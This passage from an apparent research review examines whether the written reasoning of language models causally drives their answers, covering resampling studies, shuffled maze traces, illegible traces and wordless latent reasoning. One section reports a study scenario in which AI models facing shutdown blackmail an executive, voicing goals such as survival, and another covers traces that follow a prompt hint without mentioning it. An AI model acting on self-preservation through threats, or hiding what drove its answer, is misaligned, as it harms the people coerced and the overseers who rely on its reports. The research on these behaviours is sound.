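On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate at the start of the trace, well before the text revealed a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference in how fast the probe and the reader of the text improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two datasets was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227 respectively.

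In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step to the last. One of these traces answers a question about what "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

Cutting or altering such a trace would probably not change the answer, because the model could have answered from the question alone. Since the trace adds hardly any gain, the test would reveal little about whether later predictions depend on the text. GPQA-Diamond is more informative because the forced answers improve as the trace gets longer. But a longer trace provides both more text and more positions for computation, so truncation cannot show which of them causes the improvement.

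The answer can still change after the probe reaches high confidence early on. On a question about Python 3, the probe became 90% confident in an answer that is right only for Python 2. At step 38, the trace addressed the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to the correct option.

The probe can also save computation. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. A threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond also kept 97% and saved half the tokens. (The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% and 30%.)

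### Branching from a chosen sentence

Forcing the model to answer right after a sentence can miss that sentence's importance if its effect comes through what the model writes next. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which gives 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, with only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to 19. If it is forced to answer right after that sentence, it has not yet done the conversion, so the sentence looks useless.

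Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and ten MATH problems that it solved between 25 and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, with an average of 144 sentences. At every sentence $S_i$ they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. The importance of the sentence is

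$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when $S_i$ stays, and $A'$ is the final answer when $T_i$ replaces it. The sign $\not\approx$ restricts the comparison to replacements with a clearly different meaning, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two answer distributions differ.

This works much like a randomised experiment. Both sets of continuations follow the same earlier text, so the model's internal state is the same until the sentence begins. The sampler's random draws then determine which sentence the model writes. If the model had already settled on an answer internally, that would affect both sets equally. A systematic difference in the answers must therefore come from the tokens, which is good evidence for the conditioning account. However, the method doesn't hold length constant, because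 one plan may lead to a longer trace than another.

Sentences that state a plan or express doubt had the highest importance on this measure. Calculations had the highest importance with forced answers, probably because a plan largely determines which calculations follow. In the binary example, the model's chance of ending with the correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13.

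In another test, Bogdan and colleagues left the trace intact but blocked all later attention to one sentence, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results agreed with resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This test keeps the length constant, but each position holds hidden results as well as a word. Blocking attention cuts off access to both, so the test cannot show which of them the later predictions depended on.

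The study covers only ten problems, chosen because the model solved them on some attempts but not others. Individual sentences would presumably matter less on problems it always solves.

### Repaired damage and unfamiliar text

The model can hide the effect of an edit by repairing the text, for instance by restating a deleted idea a few sentences later. Unfamiliar wording alone can also change an answer.

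Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address both problems by resampling in *Thought Branches*. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that it faces shutdown and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The assistant sometimes threatens to expose him. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

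Because a model can restate an idea after it is removed, they deleted a sentence, resampled, and repeated this whenever a sentence with a similar meaning appeared later. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds needed to eliminate it. They then compared the outcomes of traces with and without the idea. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Some sentences therefore have little influence on what the model does, even when the trace as a whole matters.

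To deal with unfamiliar text, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. Some were handwritten, and some came from another model or from the same model's other traces. For the rest, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. They call such text on-policy, meaning the model could plausibly have written it there.

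The on-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing much more than the others did, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The effects of the other sentences were mostly close to zero. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model carried on as if the inserted sentence were not there, and includes a similar test on MATH problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | MATH |
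|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

Resampling makes a changed answer easier to interpret. The new sentence comes from the model's own predictions for that context, so strange text is unlikely to have caused the change. However, the method can only test sentences the model might write, which may exclude an obvious falsehood.

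The results also show that unfamiliar text can hide an effect as well as create one. In the blackmail scenario, the model often ignored foreign sentences, so a test using only those would have underestimated how much the text matters. But on the MATH problems, the model ignored handwritten sentences least often and its own most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Handwritten edits such as those of Lanham and colleagues are therefore not always a weak test.

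### Moving a trace away from its hint

Macar and colleagues also tested whether the words of a trace can carry an influence without the internal state that produced them. They gave the 14-billion-parameter model MMLU questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions where the hint made the model give that answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

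They then removed the hint from the prompt and pasted in the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on. They sampled 100 completions at each length. The model gave the hinted answer more and more often as the pasted text grew, usually without a jump at any particular sentence.

The model had to recompute its keys and values from the pasted text, without the hint in its context, so anything it had worked out from the hint but not written down was lost. The words must therefore have carried the bias, which filler could not have done.

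Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the curves. First, Macar and colleagues selected traces that had ended in the hinted answer, and such traces would favor that answer whatever had caused them. The results therefore show that the text steers the model, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the steering comes from the hint. Second, the last sentences of a trace tend to state the answer, so the end of each curve may reflect copying. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) found that models given worked reasoning rely mainly on a visible final answer and have trouble deducing the answer from the steps alone. The gradual rise earlier in the traces is harder to explain by copying.

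### Training on traces from the wrong maze

The most striking evidence that content matters little comes from small models trained on mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace of the standard search algorithm A*, and the correct path. The trace lists the cells the algorithm examines, with the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left.

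For a second set of models, they shuffled the traces among the mazes. Each example still had the correct path, but the trace before it described a search through an unrelated maze. A third set learned from mazes and paths alone. At test time, the models trained with traces wrote their own trace and then a path. The table shows the percentage of correct paths on 1,000 new mazes of the kind used in training, and on 1,000 cave-like mazes, a kind none of the models had trained on.

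| Mazes in training | Traces in training | Same kind of maze | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Swapped traces worked at least as well as correct ones here, and much better for the mazes with random walls. A program that checked the traces step by step found no valid ones from the models trained on swapped traces. For the models trained on correct traces, 97.7% of the correct paths on loop-free mazes followed a valid trace, and 81.1% on the mazes with random walls. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths weakened the connection further. It raised the accuracy of the correct-trace model on random walls from 56.2 to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces among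 its correct paths fell to 43.4%. (The check is strict, since one illegal step makes a whole trace invalid.)

So a model can benefit from training with traces even when those traces are meaningless. This seriously weakens the idea that traces help by teaching a model to reason in steps. But the experiment compares models that were trained differently, and it doesn't show whether either model uses its own trace at test time.

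The swapped traces had no connection to the maze, so reading them could not have helped the model trained on them predict the path. It may have learned to use the trace's positions for its own computation, as the transformers of Pfau and colleagues used dots. If so, most of the rise from 10.0 to 83.3% is a compute gain. But the training may also have improved the network itself, since even a trace from the wrong maze shows how cells and distances relate. Forcing this model to answer without a trace would help tell these explanations apart.

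The model trained on correct traces may work quite differently, despite its similar score. A model can come to depend on its text even when different training would have made the text unnecessary, as the small transformers in He and colleagues' study came to depend on their running products.

One result in *Beyond Semantics* is weak evidence that this happened with the mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues used a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes and varied the share of traces that were swapped. As that share rose, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. Models may instead learn to use reliable traces and ignore unrelated ones, and do neither well with a mixture. If models never used the traces, a few swapped ones should have done little harm. Settling the question would require altering a finished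 trace from the model trained on correct traces and checking whether the model's path changes to match.

### Traces that people cannot read

*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens of a reasoning trace store the state of a computation between one forward pass and the next, and that they can do so whatever they mean in English. An invalid or garbled trace could therefore still carry information that the model uses in its answer.

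Jose's paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* seemed to offer natural examples of this, because traces from DeepSeek-R1 often turned into gibberish. But much of the gibberish probably came from a faulty setup. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, reran the experiment on 100 GPQA-Diamond questions without answer options, with three traces per question, using a different company's servers. GPT-4o graded how hard each trace was to read:

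| | Original servers | Other servers |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more (%) | 20.3 | 0 |
| Correct answers (%) | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| Incorrect answers (%) | 40.3 | 28.8 |

On the questions with the least legible original traces, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun. Illegible reasoning was therefore no better than readable reasoning, and probably worse. The comparison does not show that the illegible text itself caused the extra errors, because whatever made the text illegible may also have made the answers worse.

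Jose accepted that the server problem undermines some of the paper's claims, but still thinks the models made some use of the illegible text. Continuing with illegible text could be better than stopping early, even if readable reasoning would have helped more. The rerun did not test this by cutting each trace where it becomes illegible and asking the model for an answer.

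## Extra steps of computation without written words

A trace that people cannot read may still carry results from one forward pass to the next. Some researchers also train models to take extra steps in sequence without producing any text. These models can serve as a control for serial computation, which filler tokens cannot. If wordless steps helped as much as written ones, a trace would matter because it stores intermediate results, not because it is language.

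### Feeding the last vector back into the network

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took the vocabulary out of the generation loop. Their method, Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), skips the sampled token and uses the final-layer vector at one position directly as the input at the next:

$$E_{t+1}=\begin{cases} e(x_{t+1}) & \text{when the model writes}\\ h_t & \text{when it takes a wordless step}\end{cases}$$

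Here $E_{t+1}$ is the input at position $t+1$, $e(x_{t+1})$ is the embedding of a sampled token, and $h_t$ is the final-layer vector, called a continuous thought. Each thought requires a full forward pass, just as a sampled token does.

An ordinary model has never received such inputs, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on written solutions. At each later stage, they replaced one more written step with one or two continuous thoughts, starting from the beginning of the solution, until only the answer remained in words. They scored the model only on the text after the thoughts and did not specify what a thought should contain, so training favoured whatever made that text easier to predict.

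### What each pair of arms isolates

The experiments used GSM8K and two logic tasks built from invented words. ProntoQA asks whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. ProsQA requires the model to search a graph of rules such as "Every terpus is a brimpus" to decide whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. A typical ProsQA question has 36 links among 23 names, and the shortest path to the answer takes about four steps. Coconut used six thoughts on each task. Scores are percentages.

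| Training, and what comes before the answer | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, nothing | 16.5 ± 0.5 | 93.8 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 1.0 |
| Answers only, pause tokens | 16.4 ± 1.8 | 77.7 ± 21.0 | 75.9 ± 0.7 |
| No stages, continuous thoughts | 14.4 ± 0.8 | 52.4 ± 0.4 | 76.1 ± 0.2 |
| Stages, nothing | 21.6 ± 0.5 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 95.5 ± 1.1 |
| Stages, pause tokens | 24.1 ± 0.7 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.8 |
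| Stages, continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 97.0 ± 0.3 |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.8 | 77.5 ± 1.9 |

On GSM8K, writing out the solution scores 26.4 points higher than answering immediately. Staged training adds 5.1 points while the model still answers in one pass, so that gain comes from the training alone. Adding pause tokens to the same training adds 2.5 points, which is the benefit of processing more positions in parallel. Replacing the pause tokens with fed-back vectors adds another 10.0 points. Both conditions use the same number of extra positions and the same training schedule, so the difference comes from letting later steps start from the finished result of earlier ones.

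The last 8.8 points, between Coconut and the written chain, are harder to interpret because the two arms differ in more than the use of written words. They also differ in training and in the number of steps, since the written solutions are about 25 tokens long.

Extra depth did not help without the right training. A model that used continuous thoughts but was trained without the staged schedule scored 14.4%, lower than a model that answered immediately, even though it ran six more passes in sequence. The transformers that Pfau and colleagues trained on dots also needed training on written chains to learn what to compute at each position.

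The 10-point gain also can't be attributed to added computation alone. The vector that Coconut feeds back in GPT-2 has 768 components, so it can hold far more than a sampled token. Coconut removes the words but may well pass on more content than a written trace does. A model can use an extra serial step only if something carries the result forward, so no control of this kind could add serial steps without also passing on content.

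### Why the graph search ranks the arms differently

On ProsQA the written chain barely beats an immediate answer and scores 19.5 points below Coconut. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the model having to write down one branch of the graph before it can tell where the branch leads. When it reaches a dead end, it often invents a link that isn't in the question. A continuous thought could keep several branches open. To look for this, they made Coconut switch to words after one or two thoughts and measured the probability of each possible next name. In one example, the most probable name after one thought had a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts, the most probable name was on a different branch and had a probability of 0.87. They compare this with breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time.

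Hao and colleagues' own controls weaken this explanation. After the same staged training, the model scored 96.6% with pause tokens and 95.5% with neither pause tokens nor thoughts, so most of the advantage over writing comes from the training, not the thoughts. They acknowledge that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the logic tasks. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated the probability test in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* and found the same search-like pattern in the model with pause tokens, which has no feedback.

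GSM8K problems allow fewer such shortcuts. In one, John cuts his grass to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4, it grows half an inch a month, and each cut costs $100. Finding the yearly cost takes four steps: 4 − 2 = 2 inches of growth, 2 / 0.5 = 4 months between cuts, 12 / 4 = 3 cuts a year, and 3 × 100 = 300 dollars. The model needs each result before it can take the next step. In ProsQA, by contrast, the question contains all the links, so a network might be able to check many of them at once.

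The low score for writing on ProsQA also depends on the model and the training run. In *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), the best written-chain version of GPT-2 reached 85.3% on the validation questions, against 99% for Coconut, with one training run of each. A Llama model with one billion parameters reached 90.6% with written chains in an experiment by Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*

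### Stored results or placeholders

A rise in accuracy does not by itself show that the vectors hold anything about the problem. Aswal and colleagues tested whether they do by removing them at test time. They retrained GPT-2 with Coconut, with pause tokens on the same schedule, and with a mixed version of Coconut that kept returning to other training stages. They also included CODI, which trains the vectors to end in the same internal state that the model reaches after written reasoning. The table gives accuracy with the extra positions and then without them.

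| GPT-2 model | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens, staged training | 26.4 → 21.4 | 95.4 → 95.6 |
| Coconut | 35.7 → 7.7 | 98.0 → 97.8 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 30.8 → 39.1 | 96.0 → 91.8 |
| CODI | 41.8 → 25.6 | 80.0 → 80.0 |

Coconut needs its continuous thoughts on GSM8K but not on ProsQA. Without them, its accuracy on GSM8K drops to 7.7%. That drop exaggerates their value, though, because GPT-2 trained to answer immediately gets about 16%. Coconut has evidently come to depend on input that a different model would not need.

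The mixed version does better on GSM8K without its thoughts, probably because its training kept including full written solutions, so it writes the steps out when it has no thoughts. Cui and colleagues saw a similar model write out the remaining steps when they gave it fewer thoughts. If the mixed version also did this, it scored 8 points higher with written steps than with wordless ones, using the same weights.

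Aswal and colleagues also moved thoughts between questions. They ran a model on one question and then on a partner question with a different answer. In the second run they restored the thought vectors from the first, one layer at a time, and measured

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{partner}}},$$

where $D$ is how far the output probabilities are from those of the first run. A recovery of 1 means that the thoughts brought back the first question's output completely. On ProsQA the thoughts recovered nothing. On GSM8K, restoring all of them recovered more than restoring the whole prompt did, for CODI and both versions of Coconut. So on mathematics the vectors do carry results specific to the question, and the answer depends on them.

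Reading numbers from the vectors is less informative. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut's first thought often decodes to an intermediate value in the calculation. But Aswal and colleagues could read correct intermediate values more often from the pause-token model than from CODI, even though CODI scored 15 points higher.

The case that continuous thoughts act as placeholders comes mainly from *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, then gave them MMLU questions and randomly swapped the reasoning between questions. Swapping written traces lowered accuracy from 63–75% to 24–43% and changed 53–75% of the answers. Swapping continuous thoughts shifted accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points and changed 8–23% of the answers.

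This is good evidence that those models ignored most of what their thoughts contained, but the setup made that likely. GPT-2 solves ProntoQA almost perfectly after staged training with no thoughts, so the vectors could add little there, and MMLU mostly tests knowledge. Written traces also tend to name an option, and a model that copies the letter from another question's trace will usually be wrong. The swap therefore shows that thoughts can be placeholders, while Aswal and colleagues' results on GSM8K show that they need not be. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar result for four models that reason about images with continuous vectors. Each kept roughly the same accuracy in at least one test that replaced its vectors with uninformative ones.

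Cui and colleagues used random noise instead of swaps. After the reasoning had finished, they added the noise to the vector that stood for the latent reasoning, or to the last written token before the answer. The noise was about a hundred times as large as a typical latent vector. They included two methods that tie the vectors more closely to written steps. In *SIM-CoT* (2025), a helper network learns to reconstruct one written step from each thought. CoLaR trains each vector to match the average of several consecutive tokens. The table shows accuracy before and after the noise was added.

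| Method | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama 1B | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.1 → 3.8 | 37.0 → 20.6 | 97.8 → 89.0 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| CODI | 43.6 → 8.9 | 55.6 → 27.5 | 80.8 → 80.8 | 100.0 → 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 42.2 → 7.1 | 56.0 → 10.1 | 80.6 → 75.6 | 100.0 → 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 18.4 → 2.8 | 25.2 → 3.3 | 77.5 → 46.8 | 98.2 → 60.9 |
| Written chain | 43.6 → 0.1 | 61.7 → 0.0 | 81.0 → 0.0 | 90.6 → 0.4 |

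The split between the two tasks appears again, except with CoLaR, whose vectors matter on both. Cui and colleagues contrast the wordless methods with the written chain, whose score falls to almost zero everywhere. That contrast is doubtful, because a model that had lost its reasoning on ProsQA could still get half the questions right by guessing between the two options. A score near zero suggests the noise stopped the model from producing a proper answer at all, particularly as the rest of the written trace was still readable.

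### How much of the shortfall is due to training

Before noise is added, CODI's wordless steps match the written chain on GSM8K with GPT-2, both scoring 43.6%. Aswal and colleagues got nearly the same result, with 41.8% against 41.9%. Words are therefore not necessary at test time for a small model on school mathematics, and the written steps seem to matter because they hold intermediate results.

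However, the written solutions in this training data contain little language, since they are bare formulas such as "4-2=2". CODI also learned its wordless steps from written ones, so we can't tell from the match whether a model could have learned them without text. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) separates language from storage in another way, by having the model reason in discrete tokens that are not words.

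Coconut's shortfall on the same task looks mostly like a training problem. Cui and colleagues found that later training stages overrode what the model had learned in earlier ones, so they kept mixing earlier examples back in. This raised GPT-2's accuracy with Coconut from 34.1 to 41.1% and closed about three quarters of the gap to the written chain, without any extra steps at test time. One of their tables lists the improved model at 34.1%, probably by mistake. *SIM-CoT* reports a gain of 8.2 points for Coconut on GPT-2 from a helper network used only during training.

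The gap is wider with a larger model. Llama 1B scores 61.7% with written chains, 56.0% with the best wordless method and 37.0% with Coconut. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut improved on an immediate answer by 5.7 points in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and by 1.4 points in one with 8 billion. They suggest that more training on language makes it harder to switch a model to vectors. Another possible explanation is that Cui and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2's weights but trained only a small set of added weights for Llama, which may not be enough to teach a model an unfamiliar kind of input. Either explanation could account for the wider gap, so these results cannot show that larger models need words.

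Giving the model more wordless steps has not closed the gap so far. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31.3 and 33.5% as the number of thoughts rose from 6 to 21, and 21 is close to the length of a written solution in Hao and colleagues' data. Hao and colleagues saw accuracy drop slightly and training loss spike when they went from two thoughts per written step to three. *SIM-CoT* attributes such failures to thoughts becoming nearly identical as their number grows. In an extreme case from *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026), Coconut did worse than an immediate answer, and its thoughts decoded to little but the marker that precedes an answer. Accuracy may stay flat because the added vectors carry nothing new, in which case the extra passes ran in sequence but did not build on one another.

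### Repeating layers instead of adding positions

A recurrent-depth model adds serial steps without adding positions. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the input tokens into vectors $\mathbf e$. A block $R$ of four layers then runs over and over, and two more layers turn the result into next-token probabilities:

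$$\mathbf s_i = R(\mathbf e, \mathbf s_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1,\dots,r.$$

The starting state $\mathbf s_0$ is random noise, and each round uses the input again along with the previous round's state. With $r$ rounds, a token passes through $2+4r+2$ layers, so 32 rounds take it through 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on 800 billion tokens of ordinary text, with much code and mathematics, and randomly varied the number of rounds. Huginn avoids Coconut's training problems because it doesn't need to have written steps replaced in stages. At test time, more rounds improved its scores, sometimes dramatically, so more serial computation helps even when the model writes nothing extra. Scores stopped improving after fewer rounds on OpenBookQA, which needs little reasoning, than on GSM8K.

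Extra rounds did not replace written reasoning, though. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on GSM8K with an instruction that suppressed written reasoning. No increase in rounds brought its accuracy close to the 24.9 or 38.1% (depending on the scoring) that it reached with a written chain. Both conditions use the same weights, so different training runs cannot explain the gap. But Huginn's training text included worked solutions, so answering without the steps is less familiar to it. Writing out a solution also uses far more computation. At 32 rounds per token, a 100-token solution passes through 13,200 layers in sequence, a hundred times as many as one answer without written steps.

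## How much a generated thought raises the probability of the text that follows

The experiments so far counted correct answers. This score changes only when the model's answer changes, and it requires questions with known answers. Researchers can instead use the model's next-token probabilities to measure how much a generated thought raises the probability of the words that follow in any text.

### The gain in nats

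Let $c$ be the context, $z$ a thought that the model writes after it, and $x$ the token that really comes next. The log-probability gain is

$$G(z)=\log p(x\mid c,z)-\log p(x\mid c)=\log\frac{p(x\mid c,z)}{p(x\mid c)}.$$

Gains computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72. If a thought raises the correct token's probability from 0.20 to 0.35, the gain is ln(0.35/0.20), or about 0.56 nats. A rise from 0.80 to 0.95 is also 15 percentage points but gains only 0.17 nats, because the gain depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. A thought that makes the correct token less likely has a negative gain.

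Gains add up across tokens, so the measure also works for long passages. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), one model writes a plan for the next chapter of a book, and another computes the perplexity of the real chapter with and without the plan. The plan's score is the percentage by which it lowers perplexity. A gain of 0.1 nats per token corresponds to a fall of about 10%.

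### Quiet-STaR: a thought after every token

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained the open model Mistral 7B to write a short hidden thought after every token of ordinary web text. An earlier method, STaR, had trained models on reasoning that led to correct answers. Quiet-STaR needs no questions, because the next words of the text take the place of the answer. It processes stretches of 256 tokens in three steps:

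1. **Think.** After every token, the model writes several thoughts of a fixed length, such as 12 tokens, between a learned start marker and a learned end marker. Each thought can attend to the text before it and to its own earlier tokens, but not to other thoughts. The model can therefore extend the thoughts at all positions in parallel.
2. **Talk.** The model predicts the next token with and without the thought. A small added network, the mixing head, chooses a weight $w$ and combines the two sets of scores as $w\,\ell_{\text{thought}}+(1-w)\,\ell_{\text{direct}}$.
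3. **Learn.** Training makes a thought more likely if it predicted the next few tokens of the real text better than the average thought at the same position did.

If $X$ stands for those next few tokens, $p_j$ for the mixed prediction after thought $j$, and $\bar p$ for the average prediction over all thoughts at that position, the reward is

$$r_j=\log p_j(X)-\log \bar p(X).$$

The mixing weight limits how much thoughts affect the model's predictions early in training, when thoughts are unfamiliar input and would make those predictions worse. When Zelikman and colleagues removed the mixing head and always used the prediction after the thought, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, and its benchmark scores did not improve.

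This reward compares thoughts with one another rather than with no thought. All thoughts in a run have the same length, so they add the same amount of computation. Differences in reward therefore depend only on which tokens a thought contains, and training favours useful content. Zelikman and colleagues also tried rewarding the difference between predictions with and without a thought. That worked well too, but comparing several thoughts did better by about half a point on GSM8K and 3 points on CommonsenseQA.

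### Which tokens gain

On average, the thoughts hardly improved the prediction of a token. Most tokens gained nothing, while a small share of hard tokens gained a lot. Easy tokens, such as the one that completes "the person is run-", don't need a thought. They also have less room to improve. A token that already has a probability of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05 nats, while one at 0.05 can gain up to 3.

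Thoughts seemed to help most where the text required recalling something, such as the name of a theorem or the next step of a proof. In a passage on how to make magnesium nitride, the model used the thought to begin writing out the reaction of magnesium with nitrogen. This made the text's next mention of heating the metal easier to predict.

Other useful thoughts were rough drafts of the next words. For example, the model wrote "to be the more difficult" just before a passage that described half of a proof as "trickiest for students". Such a draft may help by settling what to say next, but a model also tends to copy its own earlier words, and this tendency alone can raise a token's probability.

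### Benchmark scores without training on the task

Zelikman and colleagues then tested the model on questions it had not trained on, in per cent:

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.9 | 36.3 |
| After Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath (technical web pages) | 10.9 | 47.2 |
| After Quiet-STaR on C4 (general web pages) | 8.1 | 42.6 |

The GSM8K scores are low partly because the model had to answer directly, using only its hidden thoughts. Longer thoughts gave higher scores. Zelikman and colleagues also trained Mistral on the same web text without thoughts. This version predicted difficult tokens less well than the one trained with thoughts, so the text alone does not explain the improvement.

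In another test, the model wrote out a visible chain of thought, with hidden thoughts before each word, and its final answer was the majority vote over eight solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.6% to 47.7%. The test used only 128 problems, so the number of correct answers rose from 52 to 61, which could be chance.

The most relevant comparison for our question is between Quiet-STaR's thoughts and pause tokens. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that reasoning in language helps much more than pauses, but they did not train or test a model with pauses. They cite a gain of 1.9 points on CommonsenseQA that Goyal and colleagues got by adding pauses only in fine-tuning, against 10.9 points for Quiet-STaR. When Goyal and colleagues also added pauses in pretraining, the gain was 7.9 points. Their model was much smaller than Quiet-STaR's and was fine-tuned on each task. The experiments differ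 too much for this comparison to show how much of Quiet-STaR's gain comes from the content of the thoughts.

### RLP: the gain as a training reward

Quiet-STaR is now mainly of historical interest, but newer methods use the same idea with much longer thoughts. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a paper mostly from NVIDIA, made the log-probability gain the reward in the last phase of pretraining:

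$$r(z)=\log p_\theta(x\mid c,z)-\log \bar p_\phi(x\mid c).$$

The first term uses the model's current weights, $\theta$. The second comes from a baseline that predicts the same token without a thought. Its weights, $\phi$, follow the model slowly, moving a thousandth of the way towards $\theta$ after every update:

$$\phi\leftarrow 0.999\,\phi+0.001\,\theta.$$

Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen baseline would soon be too easy to beat, while one updated in step with the model would shrink the reward towards zero.

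NVIDIA's *RLP* project page gives an example in which the correct next word is "sunlight". In its thought, the model writes that the process relies on energy from the sun, so the next token is most likely "sunlight". It then only has to copy the word.

In practice, Hatamizadeh and colleagues picked one random token in each document and sampled 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens before it. They computed the reward $r_i$ of each thought and compared it with the average reward $\bar r$ of the group of $G=16$ thoughts:

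$$A_i=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

The update makes the tokens of a thought more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. Training includes no ordinary next-token loss.

Subtracting the average reward removes the baseline, because its log-probability is the same for all 16 thoughts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example with four thoughts whose rewards are −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. The last one gets a positive $A_i$ of 0.33, even though it made the correct token less likely, because the other three reduced the token's probability more. Adding one nat to every reward would leave all four values of $A_i$ unchanged.

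If the published equations describe the whole update, the baseline affects the reported reward but not what the model learns. Hatamizadeh and colleagues, however, credit the baseline with keeping training stable. They tried four update speeds for it and got average scores between 38.8% and 39.5%, a difference that could be ordinary variation between training runs.

RLP thus learns by comparing thoughts with one another, as Quiet-STaR does. But its thoughts can differ in length, so a longer one could do better because it gives the model more computation. Increasing the length limit from 64 to 2,048 tokens raised the average score from 11.5% to 42.2%, and doubling the limit to 4,096 added almost nothing. The untrained model scored 34.0%, so training with the 64-token limit lowered the score. Like the results from truncated traces, these results don't separate the effect of computation from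 that of content, and a 64-token limit probably cuts off many thoughts before they contain anything useful.

The reward also penalises misleading thoughts heavily. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.20 without a thought, and the model is equally likely to write a thought that raises it to 0.50 or one that lowers it to 0.02. Averaging the two predictions gives a probability of 0.26, which is a gain of 0.26 nats. But the average of the two thoughts' gains is −0.69 nats, because the bad thought lowers the log-probability more than the good one raises it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, in general, the average gain of single thoughts never exceeds the gain of the averaged prediction.

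### Gains, and a baseline with the same training budget

The table shows average percentage scores on mathematics and science benchmarks. Post-training here means fine-tuning on worked solutions and then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

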